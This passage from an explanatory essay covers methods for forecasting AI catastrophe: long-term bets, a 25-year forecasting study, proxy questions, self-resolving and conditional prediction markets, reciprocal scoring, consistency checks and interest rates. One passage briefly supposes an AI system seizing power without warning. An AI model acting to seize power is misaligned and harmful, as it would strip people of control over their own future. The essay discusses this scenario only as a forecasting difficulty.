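If they agree on a repayment of $200, the break-even risk is 26%. She gains on average if the true risk is higher, and he gains if it is lower.

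This works much less well for small risks. A 3% risk justifies a repayment of about $153, an interest rate of 4.3% instead of 4%. If the sceptic also sees a 10% chance that she will fail to repay him, he will want about $170, and an outsider who ignored the chance of default would infer a 13% risk from that figure. She could guarantee the repayment by setting money aside, but she makes the bet in order to spend the money early. Someone who already has more savings than she could use in ten years gains little from the bet. These bets suit people who trust each other and disagree widely, so they are a poor basis for a public market.

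The two sides could instead bet on earlier events if they disagree about what will happen before the catastrophe, but often they don't. Sempere says that discussions in late 2021 involving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, did not lead to a string of $100,000 bets. He attributes this to a lack of strong views about the near future.

### Platforms, sources and terms that may not last

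AI forecasters don't need to be paid, so they can give a probability of extinction where a market can't. But someone still has to score their long-term forecasts, and the means of scoring them may no longer exist when the questions resolve.

Platforms can change a great deal within a few years. Polymarket's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the company replaced its trading contracts and the digital token that backs them, and deleted every open order. Traders had to re-enter their orders with new software. Intrade, where Page and Clemen got their data, closed in 2013.

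The sources named in the resolution criteria can disappear too. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, studied past forecasts of ten years or more and warned that a government agency may stop measuring a variable reliably before the forecast comes due. If a source has a 3% chance of being lost each year, it has less than a 50% chance of lasting 25 years. According to *How feasible is long range forecasting*, which quotes the study, many old forecasts were also too vague to judge, and few included a numerical confidence level. Question writers can guard against lost sources by naming a substitute in advance, or people who will choose one. Changes in the meaning of a word such as "AI" are harder to plan for and can turn a clear question into a dispute about wording.

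### What a study of 25-year forecasts found

Long horizons also make it hard for forecasters to learn. Sempere notes that nobody can predict, check and improve many times on questions that take decades to resolve. Habits that work for questions about next month, such as expecting little to change, may be wrong for the long run, and a track record can make those habits look better than they are. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is a 60% chance that it won't happen within 25 years, and if it doesn't, a forecaster who said 0% every year will have a better Brier score than one who correctly said 2%.

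In his 2015 book on superforecasting, Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of the experts he had studied fell towards chance about five years out. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports on forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997, which have since come due. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 possible candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 similar questions about borders and secessions. Some participants were experts on the subject and the rest were highly educated generalists.

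The researchers compared these forecasts with two simple rules. One assigns every event a probability of zero, and the other assigns the actual base rate for the period. The second rule is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that rate in advance. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Subject and horizon | Always zero | Base rate | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
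| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores get worse with time partly because more events happen over 25 years than over five, which makes the questions harder for everyone, so comparing forecasters with the base rate is more informative. At 25 years, the nuclear experts had half the error of the base rate. They gave an average of 72% to the cases where a country did go nuclear and 9% to the rest. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about a tenth lower at 25. The experts did no better than the generalists on these questions.

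The nuclear result is impressive but rests on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries that crossed the nuclear threshold, and the study counts them repeatedly because the two groups and three horizons overlap. India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and say they chose slow-moving subjects in a calm period to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

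They also extrapolate the scores and project that, after a century, the nuclear experts would still beat a forecaster who always says 50%. This is a very weak test for rare events, since a forecaster who always says 0% would also pass it easily.

Two of the findings are useful to anyone who commissions long-term forecasts. Averaging several people's answers helped most at 25 years, where it cancelled out more of the random error. Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the horizon lengthened. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

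$$1-(1-0.10)^5 \approx 0.41$$

so a forecaster who says 10% for five years and 20% for 25 should have a reason for expecting the danger to fall. An official can check for this by asking for several horizons at once.

### How far the results carry over to AI

The nuclear experts probably did well because the subject had stable rules. Few countries had both a motive and the means to build a bomb, and the engineering was well understood. Some questions about AI are similar, such as which countries will be able to manufacture the most advanced chips in 2050. Whether the United States and China sign a treaty depends more on politics, as borders do, and the experts' knowledge gave them no advantage in forecasting borders.

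Predicting AI capabilities is a different task, because the study deliberately picked variables that change slowly and AI capabilities have changed quickly. Sempere suspects that forecasting becomes difficult after a few years in geopolitics, and may become difficult much sooner in AI. He also doubts that forecasters have thought of the right possibilities, because hardly anyone foresaw the rise of large language models.

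The closest comparison for unprecedented catastrophes is a question about nuclear war that the 1997 group answered. The experts gave it an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the generalists gave it 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts have the better score. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. The two groups' forecasts for the next 100 years were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had done better so far would not help anyone choose between them.

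All this evidence is about human forecasters. Another Astral Codex Ten post points out that even if the 25-year study generalises, it can't show whether AI forecasters have any skill over such long periods. Language models good enough to forecast have existed for only a few years, so none of their 25-year forecasts will come due before the late 2040s.

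## Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

The Brier score of a 25-year forecast comes too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the forecast, so researchers have looked for substitutes for the outcome, such as an earlier event, a later market price or another group's forecasts.

### Proxy questions

A proxy question resolves soon, and people ask it because its answer bears on another question that resolves late or never. The conditional trees study was a search for such questions. Bayes' rule shows how far the answer should move the long-run probability. Let *C* be a catastrophe caused by AI this century and *S* a warning sign that may appear by 2030. If the sign appears,

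$$\frac{P(C\mid S)}{P(\text{not }C\mid S)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(S\mid C)}{P(S\mid \text{not }C)}$$

After the sign appears, the new odds of a catastrophe are the old odds multiplied by the strength of the link, which is how many times more likely the sign is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

Suppose an official starts with a 3% probability of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing the sign if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. Seeing the sign therefore multiplies the odds by six, from 3:97 to 18:97, and raises her probability to 16%. If the sign doesn't appear, her probability falls to 1.4%.

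In 2030 she will learn whether the sign appeared, but the 60% and the 10% will still be guesses. A colleague who thinks the sign doubles the odds of catastrophe would end at 6%, and one who thinks it multiplies them by 20 would end at 38%. All three could have given the same forecast for the sign and received the same Brier score, so we can't use the score to choose among their estimates of the catastrophe.

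The official can allow for doubt about the link between the sign and catastrophe. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her figures are right and that the sign is unrelated to catastrophe, appearing 10% of the time whether or not one follows. On average, she then expects the sign 35% of the time before a catastrophe and 10% of the time otherwise. Seeing it multiplies her odds of catastrophe by 3.5, which gives a probability of 10% instead of 16%. This correction is sensible, but it depends on her guess about how much to doubt the link.

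In some fields, forecasters can check the link between an indicator and an outcome against past cases. Economists, for example, know how often certain indicators fell before a recession. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "elusive proxies". AI forecasters may also be poor at estimating these links. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around 2025 on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

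### Markets that pay a later price

A ten-year contract ties up a trader's money for ten years. A chain of ten one-year contracts would not. The contract sold in 2026 would pay, in 2027, whatever the next contract in the chain cost at that time. Each contract would work the same way except the last, which would pay $1 if the event had happened. If traders always expect the next price to be right on average, then

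$$P_{2026}=E[P_{2027}]=E[P_{2028}]=\dots=P(\text{event})$$

and today's price is the probability of the event, although nobody had to wait more than a year.

But for most of the chain, a trader's profit depends on what other traders will believe. Suppose the price is 20 cents and a trader knows that the true chance is 3%. She can buy a No contract for 80 cents. If the others correct their mistake within the year, she gets 97 cents. If they don't, she gets her 80 cents back and has lost a year's return. She needs an expected gain of about 3.2 cents to match a 4% return elsewhere, so she will bet only if she sees at least a 19% chance of a correction that year. A mistake that everybody expects to last can pass from one contract to the next until the final year. For human extinction, there is no final payment either, so the actual outcome never settles any contract in the chain.

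A simpler design has a single contract that pays its own closing price. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Nick Williams, whose company builds prediction markets, defend it in *Self-resolving information markets* (2018). They consider the obvious objection that traders will predict each other's bets instead of answering the question. The objection comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by guessing which faces the other readers will choose. They reply that share prices usually respond to a company's prospects anyway. They argue that traders need something to coordinate on, and the question is the only thing they can all see, so they should end up betting on their honest answers to it. They call this the "face value" hypothesis. They don't claim that these markets would work exactly like stock markets. One important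 difference is that a share usually carries a claim on future profits, whereas this contract's payout depends only on its own price.

In a first test with six participants, trading looked similar in ordinary and self-settling markets, but the sample was too small for statistical conclusions. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) reports a larger experiment in which the two kinds of market were about equally accurate.

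*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of this field, gives reasons not to rely on that result. Participants traded play money on the share of black balls in an urn, after each seeing a few draws of their own. The session took about ten minutes, and very few people passed a comprehension test on the rules, so they may not have noticed that one market would settle on its own price. The urn is also a poor model of the argument over AI risk, because it gave each participant unbiased evidence and no reason to think the others were biased.

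The same review describes a 78-person experiment by Slamka and colleagues (2012) in which three self-settling designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market. But the self-settling markets did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so the traders may have had no useful information for any market to collect. In another case, researchers ran a market on which psychology findings would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid out on the final prices, and no participant objected. The market's predictions were correct for 75% of the findings, but its traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

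Manipulation is harder to stop in a market that pays out based on its own closing price. In an ordinary market, a trader who corrects a false price profits when the outcome is known. Here, if a manipulator holds a false price until the close, bets are settled at that price. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, a 2024 blog post, concludes that manipulators could sometimes set the price wherever they liked. Honest traders can also hold a price in place without meaning to. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, cites an argument by Nechepurenko that prices act as focal points for traders' beliefs and are therefore brittle when traders start reacting to the price itself.

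Graefe and Weinhardt (2008), discussed by Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, propose settling a long-term market by the price in a separate market open only to experts, so that the crowd doesn't decide its own winnings. But the organiser has to know who the experts are, and finding out who is well informed is one of the main reasons to run a market. Experts and superforecasters disagree so widely about extinction from AI that the choice of panel would largely determine the answer.

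### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn money by predicting what other good forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong track records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions win larger prizes. The organiser can pay out within weeks, even if the question is about 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* suggests this might produce honest forecasts because, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to give.

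Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on an answer that took no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing only her own answer. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious. She will do the modelling whatever the others do, so they have to do it too if they want to match her.

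Another danger is that forecasters will ignore information the other team may not have. Someone who finds a relevant article in an obscure language would score better by ignoring it if the other team has missed it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 opponents independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

A bias that everyone knows about is much harder to deal with. In the paper's model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight *α* and about matching the others with weight *π*. Her best answer is

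$$f=\frac{\alpha\,E[\text{truth}]+\pi\,E[\text{others' average}]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

Karger and colleagues assume that everybody receives unbiased evidence. A forecaster's own estimate then equals the answer she expects from the other team, so she does best by reporting it honestly. Suppose, however, that she puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% but expects the other team to say 0.25%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she should answer 0.7%. The organiser would see close agreement and not learn that she disagreed. The paper's safeguard is to choose people whose past forecasts were well calibrated, but those forecasts were mostly about events within a year or so.

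The main experiment tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One competed for $100 prizes on accuracy, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the control group's winners were drawn by lot. Seventeen superforecasters also answered. The errors below are medians, with lower values better, on a scale where 0 is the control group's average and each unit is one of its standard deviations.

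| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error of full range of estimates | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Scored against the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On best estimates, people scored against the panel did as well as people scored against reality (p = 0.40 for the difference) and better than the control group (p = 0.001). When the researchers also counted estimates of the best and worst cases, scoring against the panel produced only about two-thirds of the improvement that scoring against reality did, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.03). An official worried about catastrophes would mostly want these estimates of extreme outcomes.

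This is good evidence that predicting a respected panel makes people try harder. But the questions resolved in under four weeks and had plenty of public data, so participants could expect the panel to be close to the truth. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the panel may be badly wrong.

The second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for deaths in 2021. Some of the ranking fits later research, such as the small benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people. The single policy both teams ranked highest, a strict three-week stay-at-home order, has weaker support in later studies, although the orders governments imposed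 were usually looser.

Two skilled groups working separately had agreed closely about policies, but their pooled baseline forecasts, which could be checked directly, were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September, almost three times the forecast.

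In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. This distortion is small, but these forecasters had little reason to expect the other team to think differently from them.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. An expert predicts the other models' answers before and after seeing one model's answer, and that model receives a reward for any improvement in the predictions. The paper proves that answering honestly is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. However, models trained on similar text may share mistakes, and a shared mistake also helps the expert predict the other models' answers.

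### Markets that stop at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, combine peer scoring with a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and the organiser scores everyone else against the final forecast. If the forecast before a trader was *q*′, hers is *q* and the final one is *r*, she receives an amount proportional to

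$$r\ln\frac{q}{q'}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'}$$

This is the reward from Hanson's logarithmic rule, with the final forecast in place of the outcome. Suppose the organiser multiplies it by $1,000 and a trader moves the market from 10% to 20%. She gains $85 if the final forecast is 25% and loses $37 if it is 10%.

The final trader has seen all the earlier forecasts and has evidence of her own, so her forecast should be a better guide to the truth than any of them. But earlier traders can influence it. They earn more for agreeing with the final forecast when both forecasts are confident than when both are hesitant, so they may be tempted to exaggerate to make the final trader more confident.

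The flat fee deals with this temptation by guaranteeing that at least *k* other traders stand between any scored trader and the end. As they add their own evidence, her influence fades. The paper gives an upper limit on how far she can expect to pull the final forecast away from her true belief:

$$\frac{(1-2\eta)\,(1-\delta)^k}{4\,\eta\,(1-\eta)}$$

Here *η* is the probability of the least likely piece of evidence a trader might receive, and *δ* measures how well the evidence separates a Yes from a No. Keeping the pull below one percentage point takes 38 later traders if each trader's evidence points the right way 72% of the time, and 269 if it does so only 57% of the time. Evidence about AI in the 2050s is probably closer to the weak case, so the organiser would need a very large number of traders or have to accept some exaggeration.

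Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no trader can gain by lying if the rest are honest, so honesty is an equilibrium. They assume that traders are rational and indifferent to risk, and that traders start from the same probabilities and differ only in the evidence they have seen since. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones saw. Each trader's evidence must also be at least slightly informative and, given the true answer, independent of the other traders' evidence.

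Most of these assumptions are also standard for ordinary prediction markets, but there the outcome corrects the market when they fail. They fail badly for AI risk. Experts and superforecasters have read many of the same arguments and still disagree widely, so they don't start from the same probabilities. Their evidence isn't independent either, because people read the same reports and many AI forecasters run on the same few models. If all the traders learned from one mistaken report, the final trader would repeat its mistake and the market would reward everyone else who had repeated it.

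In one of the other equilibria, everyone repeats the same number and is paid nothing, because nobody improves on the previous forecast. This is an advantage over simpler schemes that pay people for agreeing.

Random stopping also makes manipulation harder. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* estimates that if 5 of 100 traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them sets the final forecast is about 5%. The post finds that the value of a market on "Will AI destroy humanity?" depends on how the danger would develop. If weak evidence accumulates over the years, later traders will know more, and today's traders have a reason to anticipate their forecasts. If life continues normally until an AI system seizes power, later traders will know nothing new until it is too late, so the market would tend to underestimate the risk of sudden catastrophes.

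Srinivasan and colleagues say that experiments are the most important next step. The earlier urn experiments used the simpler closing-price design. The nearest encouraging result in the 2024 review comes from peer betting, a related method. Participants had to work out which of two boxes the experimenters had picked, and could do an unpaid task to see another marble drawn from it. People betting on other participants' answers did fewer of these tasks than people betting on the true answer, but more than people with no such incentive, and the extra effort made their answers more accurate. *Evidence Markets* (2026) is less encouraging about real platforms. It finds that the guarantees of peer prediction don't fully carry over when the same people both trade and check evidence, so it proposes a language model as the default judge, with traders staking money to dispute its rulings.

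### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Related probabilities have to obey the rules of probability, and anyone can check this on the day of the forecast. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, devised ten such checks. The chance of an event and the chance that it doesn't happen must add up to 100%. The chance of a US-China treaty, multiplied by the chance that a treaty would include inspections, must equal the chance of a treaty with inspections. Another check tests proxy questions:

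$$P(C)=P(C\mid S)\,P(S)+P(C\mid\text{not }S)\,(1-P(S))$$

Suppose an AI forecaster puts an AI catastrophe at 3% and a warning sign at 11.5%. It also puts the catastrophe at 40% if the sign appears and 2% if it doesn't. The last three answers imply a risk of 6.4%, so at least one of the four is wrong. The official can ask the system to reconsider, but she can't tell from this check which number to change.

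To measure the size of an error, Paleka and colleagues treat the answers as market prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For an event given probability *a* and its opposite given probability *b*, the profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

A forecaster fails one of these simple checks when its inconsistency score reaches 0.01, roughly the score for giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed more than half of them. The threshold also allows large relative inconsistencies when probabilities are small. A forecaster that gives a treaty 1% and "no treaty" 97% scores only 0.005 and passes, although the second answer implies a 3% chance of a treaty.

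The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The researchers used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. With all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The check on conditional probabilities, like the one about treaty inspections, had the strongest correlations, from 0.69 to 0.92. Some other checks did not help predict accuracy. On the news questions, for example, models that did worse on the simple check of an event and its opposite were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

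This is partly because better models tend to do better on most tasks. In the same experiment, scores on a general knowledge test correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.38 to 0.55. The models are also from 2024, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not hold for later ones.

A forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that prompts GPT-4o-mini with several related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks it used, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. Two systems could pass all ten even if one put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the other at 17%.

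Consistency checks therefore give good reason to reject forecasts that fail them but only weak reason to accept those that pass, especially if the developer has optimised for consistency. FutureSearch reconciles its forecasts with one another, so their consistency would mostly confirm that this step worked. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether the correlation between consistency and accuracy holds over several years.

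### Long-run beliefs in interest rates

Financial markets already contain bets on the distant future, and far more money is at stake in them than on Polymarket. In January 2023, Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued in *AGI and the EMH* that anyone who expects transformative AI soon should expect high real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). "EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices reflect what investors know. People who expect AI to make them much richer soon will want to borrow and spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect it to kill them soon have little reason to save. Either expectation would push real rates up.

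A standard approximation for the real interest rate is

$$r\approx\rho+h+\gamma g$$

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *h* the yearly chance of extinction and *g* the growth of consumption. The last term, *γ*, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, growth at 2%, no risk of extinction and *γ* equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10%, it would be 11%.

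Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when the three economists wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would arrive. They later developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). An investor who thinks rates are too low doesn't have to wait 30 years to profit, only until other investors change their minds and rates rise. But as with the chained contracts, the market can stay wrong for longer than she is willing to wait.

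The argument has weak points. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If AI mainly made today's goods abundant, people would want to borrow against their future wealth. If it brought new goods, such as treatments for ageing, they might prefer to save for them, and rates would rise less. People who fear a catastrophe may also save as usual, because their savings matter only if they survive. And rates could be low even if some investors expect an AI boom, because others expect decades of stagnation.

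*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a different motive for saving. Maresca assumes that AI systems will take over work from people and that the rich will control more of those systems, so households compete to be wealthy when AI arrives. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. If that is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, though the result depends on the assumption about who will control the technology.

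The greater limitation for AI safety work is that good and bad outcomes would both raise interest rates, so a rise would not show which one investors expected. A moderate risk of catastrophe would also be hard to detect. A 3% chance of extinction spread over ten years adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the rate, which is easily lost among changes in inflation expectations and government borrowing. Interest rates can at most indicate whether investors expect an economic upheaval, and rates from early 2023 are poor evidence of what investors expect now.

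### Forecasters trained on old text

Astral Codex Ten describes a "dream experimental setup" for backtesting long-term AI forecasts, in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and ask it to predict them. For instance, a model trained only on text from before 1930 could forecast the next 25 or 50 years, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately because the outcomes are already known.

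Leakage of later text into the training data would be a serious problem, since a single modern preface in a scanned book could reveal the result of a war. Training a model from scratch on old text avoids the need to make it forget later events, but far less text survives from 1930 than today's models are trained on, so a poor score might mean only that the model was weak.

History also provides fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. Researchers could write thousands of questions about 1930 to 1955, but many of the answers would depend on the Second World War. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, the average over 1,000 questions is about as precise as an average over ten independent ones. Starting from several dates would help, although the later periods would overlap with the earlier ones.

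Even so, researchers could use a capable old-text model to test the other methods, which cannot test themselves. They could ask it for proxy questions, check its answers for consistency and have several copies predict one another, all as of 1930. They could then use the historical record to see which of these scores had identified the correct forecasts.

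## Asking what a policy would change

An official deciding whether to back a licensing law for AI companies needs to know both the probability of a catastrophe and how much the law would change it. Estimating that change takes a causal forecast, which compares what would happen with and without an action, given the same events beforehand. Only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can settle a bet on the difference between them. Prediction markets offer two conditional questions as a substitute: how likely is a catastrophe if the law passes, and how likely is one if it doesn't?

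### Conditional markets

A conditional market refunds every trade if its condition fails. Suppose a trader pays 5 cents for a contract on an AI catastrophe by 2040, on condition that Congress passes the law by the end of 2027. If Congress doesn't pass it, she gets her 5 cents back. If it does, she gets $1 if there is a catastrophe and nothing if there isn't. Writing *L* for the law and *C* for the catastrophe, her expected profit at a price of *x* is

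$$P(L)\,\left[P(C\mid L)-x\right]$$

which is zero when the price equals the probability of a catastrophe given that the law passes. A second market refunds its trades if the law does pass, and its price gives the probability without the law. Hanson's futarchy treats the gap between the two prices as the effect of the law. In a decision market, a rule fixed in advance turns the prices into a choice, for instance by adopting whichever policy has the better forecast.

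Refunds make unlikely policies hard to price. If the law has a 24% chance of passing, a trader who corrects a 2-cent error expects to make only about half a cent, and her money is tied up until the law passes or fails.

### The licensing law

Even if traders price both contracts perfectly, the difference between the prices can have the opposite sign from the policy's actual effect. In this hypothetical case, what happens depends on whether a serious AI incident occurs before Congress votes.

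| | Probability | Chance that the law passes | Catastrophe risk with the law | Catastrophe risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 20% | 80% | 6% | 10% |
| No incident | 80% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The law reduces the risk whether or not there is an incident. But the conditional forecasts are

$$P(C\mid L)=\frac{0.16\times0.06+0.08\times0.01}{0.24}\approx 4.3\%$$

$$P(C\mid \text{no }L)=\frac{0.04\times0.10+0.72\times0.02}{0.76}\approx 2.4\%$$

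and an official who read the gap as the law's effect would conclude that it nearly doubles the risk. The reason is that Congress mostly passes the law when things are already going badly. An incident has occurred in two-thirds of the cases where the law passes, and in only about 5% of the cases where it doesn't.

To find the effect of the law, she has to keep the chance of an incident at 20% on both sides of the comparison. Statisticians write *do*(*L*) for an action imposed from outside, as opposed to one that somebody merely observes:

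$$P(C\mid do(L))=0.2\times0.06+0.8\times0.01=2.0\%$$

$$P(C\mid do(\text{no }L))=0.2\times0.10+0.8\times0.02=3.6\%$$

The law therefore cuts the risk by 1.6 percentage points. A larger subsidy wouldn't help the official, because 4.3% and 2.4% are the correct answers to the questions being traded, and nobody can profit by moving the prices.

In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compares conditional prediction markets to observational studies in medicine. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, largely because they are richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself has little effect on mortality.

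The hidden factor can also be the decision maker's state of mind. If President Trump declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would worry about a clash with Russian aircraft, but they would also infer that he was willing to take other risks, and the price of a contract on nuclear war would reflect both. Hanson conceded in 2013 that such hidden information can seriously distort prices. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made the general argument with an imagined US election in which futarchy picks the wrong candidate.

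Some people want the conditional forecast. An insurer who knows only that the law has passed should raise her estimate of the risk to 4.3%, but an official deciding whether to back the law should not make that adjustment.

### Letting the market decide

If the market's prices determined whether the law passed, an incident could influence the choice only through those prices. Hanson's critics argue that this doesn't solve the problem. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Each coin has a market in contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price when trading closes, and refunds the bets on the other.

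Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If somebody discovers before the market closes that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the trader will collect $1. If somebody discovers that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get her money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, and traders bid coin B's price far above coin A's until everyone learned the truth about B a day before the close.

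In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result but disputes how much it matters. The bias arises only when the decision is based on information that appeared after traders set the price. In Bailey's experiment, the prices were right by the time the market closed. Hanson advises announcing when the decision will be made, using prices from just before it, and letting people with access to the decision maker's information trade. In the licensing example, everyone would know just before the vote whether there had been an incident. Prices taken then would be 6% and 10% if there had been one, and 1% and 2% if there hadn't, so both pairs would favour the law.

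Dynomight's reply is a version in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser decides and an equal chance that everyone learns the truth about coin B. Either event is equally likely to come first, so the fair price *x* of a coin B contract solves

$$x=\tfrac12(0.59)+\tfrac12(0.59+0.41x)$$

which gives about 74 cents. This is well above coin A's 60 cents and stays there until the moment of decision. Hanson agrees that the price is biased. He would open a new market before each possible decision date, with a third option of waiting. That works in principle, but each of those markets would need its own traders.

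Hanson also thinks that serious cases are rare. In one example in *Decision Selection Bias*, the market appears to favour keeping a chief executive whom the board should dismiss, but he built the example as a worst case and finds that the problem disappears under most other assumptions. More broadly, he argues in support of decision markets in *Decision Markets for Policy Advice* that bad policy comes mainly from a lack of information, and that speculative markets are good at supplying information. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* answers that the good record of prediction markets doesn't carry over to decision markets, because it comes from markets that had no effect on the events they predicted.

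A commenter on Dynomight's post takes a position between the two, arguing that a decision market may make the right choice even when the price of an unlikely option is far too favourable. Suppose doctors use a decision market to choose a cancer treatment, and one option is to amputate the left leg. This is almost certainly a bad idea, but there is a 1% chance that test results will show it to be the best option. Traders can bid up its price at little risk because they expect a refund. They will stop once their bids could lead the doctors to amputate. When Dynomight asked whether prices would converge on causal probabilities, Hanson replied only that the trades and the decision should use the same kind of conditional. He did not say which kind.

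Hanson's remedy is sound, but for a law on AI it would provide prices too late for the official. Prices from the hour before a vote could help an undecided legislator, but the official has to choose a year earlier whether to spend her time drafting the bill, before the incident that might change everyone's mind. Letting insiders trade would also mean inviting legislators and their staff to bet on catastrophes, which could scare off other traders.

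### Choosing at random

A decision market with a fixed rule can also reward traders for hiding the truth. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that this happens because the organiser can score only the forecasts for the action taken.

Suppose a regulator will adopt whichever of two safety rules has the lower forecast risk of a serious accident. The market forecasts are 10% for the first rule and 12% for the second. A trader discovers that the true risk under the first rule is 30%. If she moves the price to 30%, the regulator adopts the second rule and her trade is refunded. If she moves it only to 11.9%, the regulator adopts the first rule, which is more dangerous, and she expects to make about $540 in a market with the earlier $10,000 subsidy.

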